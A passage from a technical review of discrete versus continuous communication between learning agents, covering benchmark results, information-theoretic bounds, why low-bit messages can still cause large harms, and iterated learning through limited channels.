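In the other four games, adaptive codes did best and continuous messages worst on both kinds of image. Fixed codes beat continuous messages on cropped images in all eight tasks, which supports the case for discrete communication. On familiar images, fixed codes lost some accuracy in BankHeist and MsPacman, and the reported spreads overlap in every task. Adaptive codes scored less than half as high as continuous messages on familiar images in MsPacman.

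The team also tested agents that cooperate in two simple games. Adaptive codes did better than fixed codes in one. In the other, where agents avoid ghosts, one adaptive version did better and the other tied with fixed codes. The comparison favoured the adaptive agents, whose messages could carry up to 32 bits, while the fixed ones carried 4. In some tasks, adding a continuous option to the list of codebooks improved results, but this removes any low cap because the network can always pick that option.

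The paper's theorem includes a penalty for having many codebooks to choose from. With nine codebooks and δ = 0.05, this penalty makes the bound worse than the bound for a single fixed 73.6-bit message with the same training loss, even if the adaptive messages carried no bits. This holds for any number of samples because every term shrinks at the same rate. The theorem therefore can't explain gains from choosing among nine codebooks unless the training loss also falls.

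Among newer work, the search agents of Farooq and Iqbal show most clearly that a few bits can be worth a lot. Teams of four that sent no messages succeeded in only 13.8 percent of episodes. For teams that used the 4-bit codes, success depended on how readily the agents sent them:

- At 200 bits per episode, success was 18.9 percent.
- At 450 bits, it was 32.1 percent.
- At 800 bits, it was 38.8 percent.
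- At about 1,200 bits, it fell to 35.2 percent.

The advantage over sharing full observations is less certain. When Farooq and Iqbal gave the full-sharing teams a network as large as the one in their own method, those teams reached 36.1 percent, and the remaining difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). All the results come from one simulated environment.

Discrete messages can also reduce accuracy, as they did in the 2026 comparison of web-search results sent as text and as vectors. They seem to help most when the test data differ from the training data and the task needs only a few distinctions.

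### Bits and stakes

A cap on the information in a message doesn't limit how serious the message's consequences can be. Suppose a robot is carrying a pan of boiling water, and a one-bit message controls whether it stops or keeps moving. If a child is in the way, that bit can determine whether the child gets burned.

A harmful message may not need to carry any information. A vision module that always sends "keep moving" conveys zero bits about the image, and the robot will still hit everyone in its path. The accident bound required the designers to know that every fixed message was almost always safe, so that the probability of harm it multiplies was small. Here one fixed message is dangerous, so that probability is not small and the bound gives no useful limit.

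The cap therefore protects only against harm that requires knowledge of X. A burglar who needs 20 bits to be sure of opening the lock can still break a window without any of them. To limit harm that doesn't depend on X, the designers have to restrict what the receiver can do, for example by making the robot stop whenever a separate sensor detects someone nearby.

Information does limit one kind of change in outcomes. Suppose an outcome always lies within a range of width B, such as a success rate between 0 and 1. Compare its average when the receiver gets the real messages with its average when someone shuffles them, so that each image comes with a message about some other image. A lemma by Xu and Raginsky limits the difference to

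B × √(I/2)

where I is the mutual information between images and messages in nats. With I in bits, this is about 0.59 × B × √I.

- At 0.01 bits, shuffling can change a success rate by at most 5.9 percentage points.
- At 1 bit, the limit is 59 points.
- Above 2.9 bits, the limit exceeds B and rules nothing out.

This test also misses the module that always sends "keep moving", because shuffling identical messages changes nothing.

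If losses have no upper limit, even a tiny amount of information can have an arbitrarily large effect on expected loss. Suppose an action costs $1 trillion for one image in a million and nothing for the rest, and a sender signals "act" for exactly those rare images. Its messages carry only about 0.00002 bits per image, but they cause an expected loss of $1 million per image. If the messages were shuffled across images, the expected loss would be $1 per image. Multiplying the rare loss by a thousand multiplies the expected loss by a thousand without adding any information. A training penalty on average information would do little to prevent such signaling.

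### When a fraction of a bit matters

Small differences in information can also have large effects when many receivers build on one another's messages. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) models this with a chain of learners that estimate the probabilities of three outcomes. The true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Each learner sees one random outcome, updates its belief and passes that belief through a limited channel to the next learner. The next learner starts from the belief it receives.

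A belief consists of three counts. A learner with no evidence starts at (1, 1, 1), and each observation adds 1 to the count for that outcome. For each limit on mutual information, the researchers calculated the channel that distorts beliefs least on average, treating all possible beliefs as equally common. After 20 generations, the results fell into three broad ranges:

- Below about 7 bits, later learners did worse than the first one and never recovered.
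- Between about 7.5 and 10 bits, accuracy often dropped for a few generations, recovered and then levelled off.
- Above 10 bits, learners kept improving, almost as fast as with perfect communication.

Near the boundaries, a fraction of a bit per generation could decide whether knowledge kept accumulating or stopped growing.

Communication at low rates did harm because learners adopted whatever belief they received. With a limit of zero bits, the channel usually delivers (4, 4, 4), regardless of the sender's belief. That is equivalent to nine earlier observations, three of each outcome. A learner who then sees the most common outcome moves to (5, 4, 4) and gives that outcome a probability of 5/13, or 38 percent. A learner starting from (1, 1, 1) would give it 2/4, or 50 percent, after the same observation, which is closer to the true 70 percent. Chains limited to 2 or 3 bits did even worse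 than those limited to zero.

At intermediate rates, the channel can transmit some beliefs accurately but almost never delivers others. If a chain of learners has to pass through one of the latter to improve further, each new learner loses the progress the last one made.

Prystawski and colleagues also extend Fano's inequality to such chains. Suppose the truth is one of |V| equally likely possibilities. Let K be the total information passed between learners, or the total that their starting belief and observations provide about the truth, whichever is smaller. Then

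P(wrong answer) ≥ 1 − (K + 1) / log2 |V|

With 1,024 possibilities and 0.1 bits passed on in each of 20 generations, the total K is at most 2 bits, so the chain is wrong at least 70 percent of the time. This bound changes smoothly as K grows, so it doesn't explain the sharp changes in the simulations. Those changes depend on which beliefs the channel preserves.

The exact thresholds depend on the task, and the learners are idealized. A learner that could recognize a useless message would ignore it and do no worse than one working alone. When learners could choose successful teachers, they partly made up for a narrower channel. But a module that has learned to rely on its input may not detect when a message has become too coarse to be useful, so tightening its cap could make it perform worse than it would with no message.
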